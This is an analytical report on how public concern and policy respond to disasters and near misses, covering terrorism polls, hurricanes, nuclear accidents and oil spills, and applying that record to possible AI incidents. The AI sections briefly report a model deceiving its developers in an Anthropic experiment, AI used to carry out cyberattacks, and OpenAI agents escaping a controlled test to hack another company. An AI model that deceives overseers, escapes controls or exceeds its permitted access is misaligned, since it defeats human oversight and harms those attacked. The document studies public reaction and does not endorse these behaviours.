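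| They have gone too far in restricting civil liberties (Pew) | 36% | 27% | 32% |
| The government is doing well at reducing the threat (Pew) | 73% | 65% | 69% |

Gallup's *U.S. Fear of Terrorism Steady After Foiled Christmas Attack* (2010) found a small change in worry about terrorism, which could be due to chance. It also found that the share of people naming terrorism as the top problem rose from the low single digits to 8%, and that 70% of air travellers said they were no more concerned about their safety. Demand for protection rose much more, by 20 points among both Democrats and independents and by 11 among Republicans, who had started higher, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama Image Unscathed By Terrorism Controversy*.

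People evidently concluded that the government should do more, though they didn't feel much more at risk themselves. The news encouraged this view, because an official report soon listed the intelligence failures that had let the bomber board the plane. President Obama ordered funding for body scanners at airports, and 74% of Americans favoured making all passengers go through them.

By October, demand for protection had lost 11 of the 18 points it had gained. If the whole increase was temporary, its half-life was about seven months. That estimate is uncertain, partly because an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas during Pew's November poll, and some of the later increase may have been a reaction to that attack. The 40% in that poll was also the lowest reading since the series began in 2004. The usual level was nearer 50%, so demand may have been back to normal by October.

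Pew Research Center's *Continued Positive Marks for Government Anti-Terror Efforts* (2010) comes close to measuring nationally whether people see near misses as signs of resilience or of vulnerability. Pollsters asked why there had been no further attack in America since 2001. In November 2009, 35% said the country had mostly been lucky, and 44% credited the government. In October 2010, after the Christmas 2009 plot and a failed car bomb in Times Square, 43% said luck and 37% credited the government.

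Party loyalty also influenced the answers. Under President Bush in 2006, 58% of Republicans credited the government and 54% of Democrats credited luck. Under President Obama in 2010, 50% of Republicans credited luck and 44% of Democrats credited the government. Many people apparently choose between the two explanations according to which party is in power.

### Crying wolf

The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter did not find a "cry wolf" effect in the best-known test of whether people who have lived through a false alarm ignore the next warning, as officials often worry they will. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran threatened later that season.

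That seems to conflict with the experiments, but the situations differ. People facing Fran had detailed news about a real storm, and many had left during the last one. Those who left had learned only that leaving was inconvenient, whereas people who stay home through a near miss learn that staying was safe. Evidence from two storms also can't show how people respond after ten false alarms.

Even when forecasters estimate probabilities correctly, many warnings will look like false alarms. If officials order an evacuation whenever the chance of a direct hit is 30%, about seven in ten evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. In an extreme case, astronomers' estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3% in February 2025, then fell almost to zero within days.

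Such a rise and fall is normal when measurements improve. For example, if astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, the chance of a hit is roughly 1.3%, because Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If the next observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. Nobody made a mistake at any stage, but someone who saw only the headlines could easily think the astronomers had exaggerated.

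The false missile alert in Hawaii gave people a different reason for distrust. On 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency told residents by phone that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. The alert was evidence that the warning system was unreliable, not that an attack had become more likely. The state responded by requiring two people to approve each alert.

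The 2009 influenza pandemic killed thousands of Americans, but it was milder than health officials had feared. Congress still gave the CDC a large supplement in emergency funding. People who caught the disease and recovered might have concluded that pandemics are survivable, although the mild outcome owed a good deal to luck and a different virus could have been far deadlier.

### Near misses that stay secret

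A near miss can't change public opinion until the public hears about it. President Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced them on 22 October. In a Gallup poll conducted from 19 to 24 October, 25% named Cuba as the top problem, compared with 24% in September. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The public did not learn of this until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

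Technical near misses also often stay hidden, because only specialists can recognise them. If engineers catch a dangerous fault in a power station, a laboratory or an AI system, the public may hear about it only from the organisation responsible, which has an interest in saying that its safeguards worked. In experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, people who saw a near miss as a sign that safeguards had worked went on to take more risks.

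## When does brief concern produce lasting rules and institutions?

Concern about a disaster often fades within months or a few years, but some of the laws and organisations that follow last for decades. Political scientists explain this with the idea of a policy window, a short period when a previously politically impossible change becomes possible.

### How a policy window works

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea in the 1980s. In Kingdon's account, officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood shifts, all largely independently of one another. Specialists may spend years refining a plan that nobody in power wants to hear about. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the concept of a focusing event to this scheme. Such an event can open a window in stages:

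1. The disaster reveals a harm, and attention to it rises quickly.
2. Someone who already has a proposal presents it as the answer. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.
3. Legislators adopt the proposal while the subject is still urgent.
4. Attention moves elsewhere. The law stays in force, because repealing it would take a majority and few politicians are still interested.

A proposal that isn't ready when a disaster happens may miss its chance to become law, but that chance can evidently last longer than the initial alarm. Congress passed its main law on oil spills 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. By comparison, Americans' willingness to give up civil liberties for security faded in 2002 with a half-life of about three months. If support for a new safety law faded at that rate, only 2% of the temporary increase would remain after 17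 months. Bills may still pass that late perhaps because committees keep working on them once they have started.

### Which disasters lead to laws?

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He concludes that the highly visible damage from the Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and politicians were already divided over nuclear power.

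Earthquakes and hurricanes do similar kinds of damage but lead to different politics. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland compares what witnesses told Congress. Just after an earthquake or hurricane, they talked mainly about disaster relief. When no particular event was under discussion, witnesses on earthquakes talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, while witnesses on hurricanes still talked about relief. Earthquakes had a community of specialists with ideas to promote between disasters, as Kingdon's account requires.

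The process can still be slow. The law that created the earthquake programme dates from 1977, and Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* connects it to the earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and San Fernando in 1971. A law also doesn't guarantee much money. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal grants for reducing future damage came to less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief. States could get these grants only after a disaster, although experts agreed that the work should be done before one.

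### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with results from more than 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They asked whether the president's party did better in a county after the federal government had spent more there on disaster relief or on preparedness in the previous three years. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties, national swings and the party's previous vote share.

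Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the incumbent party's vote share by about 0.8 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on vote share. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, so preparedness received 6% of the total.

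Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of damage. Counties that had received 1% more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Nationally, 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in that cycle. The rest of the $15 comes from benefits in later cycles, after allowing for interest and wear.

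The margin of error on the 0.105% estimate means the $15 figure could be anywhere from roughly $3 to $27. A 2005 study that Birkland cites found a return of $4 per dollar, near the bottom of that range. Both figures are averages over projects that governments chose to fund. If governments chose the most urgent projects, the next dollar would achieve less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. But even a return of $3 per dollar would make neglecting preparedness expensive.

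The voting result may reflect voters rewarding money they personally receive, rather than a preference for relief over prevention. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into direct payments to individuals and collective spending, such as clearing debris, only the direct payments won votes. Almost all preparedness spending is collective. Counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief. The analysis adjusts for past votes, but it can't rule out that some counties received more relief because their support for the party was growing.

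Voters might have a reason to distrust prevention spending. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them and would punish those who spent more. The model shows that such behaviour can be rational, not that it explains real elections.

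Surveys find much more support for prevention than the election results suggest. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median person gave 48% to preparedness, about eight times the actual federal share. Participants who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave only about $5 million more to preparedness on average. People who had lived through disasters were no more supportive than others, which suggests that experience alone does not create lasting demand for prevention.

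Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters are short-sighted more directly. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

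Support is easier to win in an online survey than in an election, and the survey's participants were not a random sample, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 disaster-prevention measures to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them at general elections. Because there were so few prevention measures, and some were voted on soon after disasters, the comparison shows that such measures can pass but not that they are unusually popular.

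Both sets of findings can be true if voters approve of prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey participants knew what each governor had spent, but few real voters know what their county received for flood control. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found that Americans were equally interested in preparedness and relief, and Gilens and colleagues cite evidence from the same researchers that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

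Support for prevention also fades somewhat. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, support for more prevention spending had dropped by 6.6 points since the height of the pandemic, and support for more relief spending had dropped by 3.0. Most people still put prevention first. This support may therefore be broad and fairly durable, but people may not voice it strongly enough to protect a programme when budgets are set.

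### What survived

Several well-known disasters led to rules or organisations that outlasted the alarm.

| Disaster | Response | Time to adoption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The industry's own inspection body | 9 months | Still inspects plants |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaty on early notification of accidents | 5 months | Still in force |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Still in force |
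| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Law requiring double-hulled oil tankers | 17 months | Became the worldwide standard |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Germany's decision to close its reactors | Under 4 months | Last reactors closed in 2023 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, already existed when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Afterward it required better operator training and emergency plans for the area around each plant, and stationed inspectors at every site. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted to replace the NRC with an agency under a single head, but that did not happen. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong motive, because another accident at any company's reactor could have ruined them all. Birkland's conclusion that Three Mile Island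 had few concrete results is truer of Congress than of the NRC and the industry, which could act without winning a vote in a divided legislature.

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl accident until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, countries adopted a treaty that requires governments to report accidents that could send radiation across borders. Negotiators could work quickly because the UN's nuclear agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, and because a promise to share information is easy to make. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the far more sensitive subject of how countries run their reactors, took until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports instead of on penalties.

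After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new oil tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that a ship that hit a rock would not necessarily spill its cargo. It gave owners up to 25 years to retire their single-hulled ships. International rules followed in 1992. Once shipping companies had paid for double-hulled ships, they had little reason to want cheaper single-hulled competitors back.

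After the Fukushima accident, Germany quickly returned to an earlier policy of phasing out nuclear power. A previous government had put a phase-out into law in 2002, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives a few months before the accident. In June 2011, parliament voted to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The government later postponed the last three closures to April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted energy supplies.

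By then, German opinion had turned against the phase-out, which 71% had favoured just after the accident, but the reactors still closed. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, 59% said the exit was wrong and 34% said it was right. The two polls asked different questions, and the energy crisis was recent, but the reversal is too large for the wording to explain.

Germans are still arguing about the decision to close their nuclear plants. In March 2026, the far-right party AfD proposed restarting reactors, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026). Former plant managers and other experts wrote to the government that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). But the plants stay closed by default, and restarting them would take new money, staff and licences.

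### Four conditions, and some failures

These five cases suggest that a response is more likely to last if somebody has a proposal ready, an organisation has the staff and money to carry it out, the costs fall on a few companies rather than on taxpayers every year, and the rule has no expiry date. But the cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often such measures fail.

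Project Impact, a programme of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), met several of the conditions and still failed. FEMA created it in 1997 to help towns reduce damage before a disaster, and gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million. The programme had a clear plan and an established agency behind it. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote shifted 1.9 points further in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this result as only suggestive because other differences could explain it.

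The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in 2001, on the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where local officials credited the programme with limiting the damage. Some members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million in funding. Birkland argues that the programme was easy to end partly because FEMA's director had started it without a mandate from Congress and few local supporters fought for it. An agency's backing is therefore not enough to make a programme last if the next administration can change the agency's priorities.

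Work on New Orleans's levees fell behind schedule despite a legal commitment. The federal government expanded the work after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965. According to Healy and Malhotra, the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. The project had no expiry date, but it needed public money every year. Congress's flood insurance programme of 1956 never even started, because the House refused to fund it.

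When a rule's costs fall on a few companies, the rule seems more likely to survive once they have paid to comply, but it is harder to adopt because those companies have every reason to organise against it. That may help explain why oil spill legislation was stuck for 14 years before the Exxon Valdez spill. It also fits what happened after Fukushima, when Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make countries upgrade older reactors where practicable. In 2015, governments settled for a declaration that was not legally binding.

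A measure with an expiry date can lapse even if nobody strongly opposes it. In 1990, the United States began collecting a five-cent tax on each barrel of oil to pay for cleaning up spills. The tax expired at the end of 1994 and did not resume until 2006, while the double-hull requirement, which had no expiry date, stayed in force. But Congress can also renew a measure, as it repeatedly did with the Patriot Act's temporary powers.

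### Is it wise to make rules that last?

A rule may survive without public support because it is hard to remove rather than because it works. Legislators who act during a panic may choose whatever proposal is available, even if it addresses a different problem. Healy and Malhotra suggest that governments may have focused too much on airline security after September 11 because it was so visible to voters.

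Germany's nuclear phase-out may be an example of a lasting policy that caused serious harm. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and that the added air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the phase-out would also count the accidents and radioactive waste it avoided, but a very rare accident would have to be extremely harmful to outweigh deaths on that scale.

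In 2011, researchers studying American tanker accidents found that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62%. Congress had passed the law requiring them quickly by its own standards, but engineers had understood the design for years. A rule passed during a brief period of public concern can still be sound if experts did the careful work before the disaster.

Waiting until the alarm has passed also carries a risk, because the proposal may never be considered again. In January 2005, California officials published a warning about the state's poor flood defences, which experts called a "ticking time bomb". The state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina, when 64% of voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2% called them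 the top concern. The questions differed, so the true decline was probably smaller, but a proposal delayed for two years might still have had far fewer supporters.

A legislature can adopt a rule quickly and still require a later review. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, requires its members to meet every three years to examine one another's reports. A compulsory review makes officials reconsider a rule but, unlike an expiry date, leaves it in force if they are too busy or divided to act. Reviews are less useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a reactor and dismissing the people who know how to run it, so those decisions need more scrutiny before the vote.

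## Would an AI incident create lasting demand for safety measures?

Most Americans already want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but few voters rank AI among their top issues. An incident would therefore probably change how urgently people want safety measures more than whether they want them. This prediction is based on earlier hazards, because AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or September 11.

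### The argument over warning shots

People who write about AI risk use "warning shot" for an event that alerts people to a much larger danger by doing limited harm or revealing a dangerous ability. Some apply the term to any small AI disaster, others only to one that leads to effective action. In the looser sense, a warning shot can be either a focusing event or a near miss.

Those who expect an AI incident to create lasting demand for safety measures point out that AI has so far done little harm compared with what some researchers predict, so many people are waiting for stronger evidence, which a visible accident could provide. An accident would also show people that others share their alarm, and it could make AI a priority for those who already distrust the industry but have more pressing worries.

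Sceptics reply that the public may never learn what happened. Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment causes deaths in several cities. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story. A pandemic would be even harder to trace. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a germ that someone designed with AI's help might look just like a natural one.

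People may also get used to alarming news. Some campaigners expected evidence of an AI model deceiving its developers to cause general alarm. When an experiment at the AI company Anthropic produced such evidence, experts disagreed about what it meant, and the alarm did not follow.

An incident could even strengthen the case for developing AI faster. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a cyberattack. The company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defending against such attacks. An army that lost a battle to AI-designed drones would probably want better drones, and a pandemic would increase demand for AI in medical research.

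A third group thinks an incident's effect depends on preparation. They argue that people will recognise a warning only if someone has already explained what it would mean, and that governments will respond well only if a proposal is ready. The record of policy windows supports the claim about proposals. The claim about recognition is less certain, because reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl suggest that people who have already taken sides tend to see an accident as confirming their view. Explaining the dangers of AI in advance could prepare some people to recognise a warning but predispose others to reject it.

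### Opinion before any AI disaster

Concern about AI is already widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

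Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, though the size of the gap depended on the question. In a June Pew Research Center poll, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The gap was much smaller in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 55% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives and 34% said it would do more good than harm.

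Four of the five surveys took place before September 2026, when a series of public warnings about AI attracted wide attention, so those warnings can't explain the overall result. Support for regulation was also high before then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that between February and March, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Fear of catastrophe was already common six months after the release of ChatGPT, when Reuters published *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

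Quinnipiac's 73% figure measures concern about AI systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival. People can reasonably be concerned about a small chance of that without expecting it to happen. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood, 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Support for AI safety measures doesn't seem to depend on fear of an AI catastrophe. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, found that people supported six proposals whether or not they worried about one. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If people want these measures for other reasons, such as distrust of the companies, a disaster that made them more afraid might add little to their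 support.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight. A researcher left Anthropic because he feared AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. These were warnings about future harm, so the polls that followed can't show how people would react to a disaster.

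Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings.

Answers to two questions that pollsters had also asked Americans earlier in the year changed much less. For background, the table also includes two others that pollsters repeated before September.

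| Share of US adults | 2025 | 2026, before the warnings | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April) | 55% (19–23 March) | 53% (released 30 September) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) | |
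| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley University) | 31% | Nearly 40% (May) | |

The 39% in the September poll was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but chance could explain the rise from August. Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 people in September. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is almost 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

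Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points, which the pollsters described as little changed. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that it had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. At that pace it would have reached about 61% by late September. Two earlier polls are too few to establish a trend, but the warnings clearly did not produce a large jump on this measure.

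Even if worry did rise in September, the warnings may not have been the cause. Americans were also hearing about job losses, cybersecurity and new data centres, which had become a local issue ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November. Gallup found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs had already risen from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. Polls a month or more apart can't separate the effects of all this news.

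It is also unclear whether the small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll lasted. The October survey in Roser's comparison asked Americans how good or bad AI was for society, and 17% answered "extremely bad" while 2% answered "extremely good". Its question and answer options were different, so it can't show whether the 39% held. A YouGov survey in Britain that month also asked about other topics, including everyday use and concerns about privacy and trust.

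The warnings may have had so little measurable effect partly because they came largely from the industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Engagious also tried telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because others had warned about them, and concluded that this did not make a plausible case. A disaster would give people evidence that did not depend on a company's word.

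### Polls around actual incidents

Several AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 did real but limited harm. One was the attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In another, hackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take large amounts of private data. In July 2026, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part. The OpenAI agents' escape came later that summer.

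None of these incidents produced a clear change in national opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) asked the same question before and after Anthropic's disclosure, and the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited rose by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The Minnesota attack and the OpenAI escape both happened between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, which showed no increase in concern.

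Two other measures did rise between 2025 and 2026, Quinnipiac's by 11 points and Gallup and Bentley's by almost 9. Neither rise is good evidence that the incidents mattered, because no readings were taken just before and just after any of them. Semafor notes that attitudes in the Gallup series had been improving for two years, so part of the Gallup increase may only have reversed an earlier fall.

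These polls' results may differ from Pew's because the questions differ. Pew asks how AI makes people feel, which is close to worry, while the other pollsters ask whether it does harm, which is closer to perceived risk. Worry and perceived risk are only weakly related, so Americans may have come to expect more harm from AI without feeling much more troubled by it, though no survey seems to have tested this directly.

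Polls this far apart could easily miss a short-lived reaction. If an incident in mid-July had raised concern by 10 points and the increase had halved every month, only about 2 or 3 points would have remained by late September. The lack of visible change is therefore evidence against a large and lasting effect, but not against a brief one.

An existing panel survey could do better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,320 people about AI in June and July 2026, and 1,241 of them had also taken part in February and March. Researchers could survey them again after an incident, though they would still have trouble separating the incident's effect from that of other news.

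### How an AI incident would compare with earlier disasters

Much of what follows is inference, because it applies findings about floods, terrorism, reactors and disease to a technology with a different history.

Many AI incidents would be hard to see, unlike the oil that the Exxon Valdez left on beaches. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, neither company knew at first. A cyberattack becomes visible when it interrupts daily life. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. An attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut electricity to about 230,000 people, but only for hours, and it made little impression outside the security community. An AI incident that caused shortages would probably raise more concern than a technically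 more alarming one that stayed inside a computer network.

People would often dispute the cause as well. Everyone knew within hours that a reactor had failed at Three Mile Island, but the FBI took seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax attacks. If a criminal uses AI to attack a hospital, people could blame the criminal, the hospital's security or the company that built the model. The public already leans towards blaming the people who misuse AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. After such an attack, people might therefore demand better policing and computer security but put little pressure on AI developers.

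AI incidents are likely to recur more often than reactor accidents or major floods, because so many people use AI and new models appear every few months. Frequent incidents should keep concern high, but COVID-19 showed that people can also get used to a danger, and a long series of minor incidents might make a serious one seem routine. That habituation could start over with each new generation of models if people saw it as a new hazard, with no safety record to weigh against an accident.

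People also use AI every day, which they never did with nuclear reactors. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week. In the March survey from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% of Americans had used it to research topics they were curious about. Many use it with misgivings. In April, King's College London (2026) found that 41% of people in the UK were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it, yet 43% expected to use it in the future, compared with 26% who did not.

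Daily use of AI should make concern fade faster, because each harmless use reassures people. It also makes the benefits obvious. In the Swiss panel after Fukushima, changes in perceived benefits explained more than changes in perceived risk, and Japanese support for reactors recovered as energy prices rose. If people's jobs depend on AI, they may oppose shutting it down even after an accident that frightens them. But people could support safety standards and keep using AI. Just before the September polls by Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac came out, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

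Political division over AI risk is growing but is still smaller than it was over COVID-19. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

| Measure, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
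| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

In July 2020, the partisan gap on whether COVID-19 was a major threat to public health was 39 points. Agreement on AI policy is also broader than the table suggests. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. On handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet.

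An AI incident could divide the parties within months, as COVID-19 did. If the president's party defended the industry and the opposition attacked it, concern might last for years among the opposition's voters but barely rise among the president's. That would make a safety law harder to pass, even if average concern nationwide stayed high.

### Would an incident mainly change priorities?

Stated support for safety standards is already at 86%, so it could rise by at most 14 points. The share of people who treat AI as a priority could rise much further. In the poll that Jain reports, from 29 May to 3 June 2026, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

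Even voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction seldom made it a priority. They were 27% of the sample, and 25% of the sample held this view but left AI out of their top two issues. So about 7% of them (2 points out of 27) ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 points out of 73). Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction apparently made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI.

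Part of the reason may be that the danger seems distant. GZERO Media (2026) reports that in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The survey and Jain's poll aren't directly comparable because they differ in countries and format, but asking about the future probably raised the GZERO figure, as it did for global warming in Yeager and colleagues' experiments.

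An AI disaster would turn a future danger into a present one, and the number of people who see a danger as a top problem can then rise very fast. After September 11, the share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's top problem rose sharply within weeks but had fallen almost to zero by 2010, although personal worry about terrorism hardly changed after 2001. If AI followed the same course, most people would want safety standards before, during and after the crisis, but the strong pressure on politicians to introduce them would be temporary.

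A disaster could still increase support for stricter and more expensive measures, which fewer people favour now. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The figures for standards come from a question that asked respondents to accept slower development. That is a mild drawback, since 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slower development would be a good thing.

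That kind of support may also be the quickest to fade. Americans' willingness to give up civil liberties after September 11 had a half-life of about three months. If an AI disaster raised support for a halt from 30% to 60%, and the extra support faded at the same rate, the majority would last less than two months. Even the oil spill law that followed the Exxon Valdez took 17 months to enact. So a halt that depended on majority support would have to come from a body that could act much faster, or from a law that was nearly finished before the disaster.
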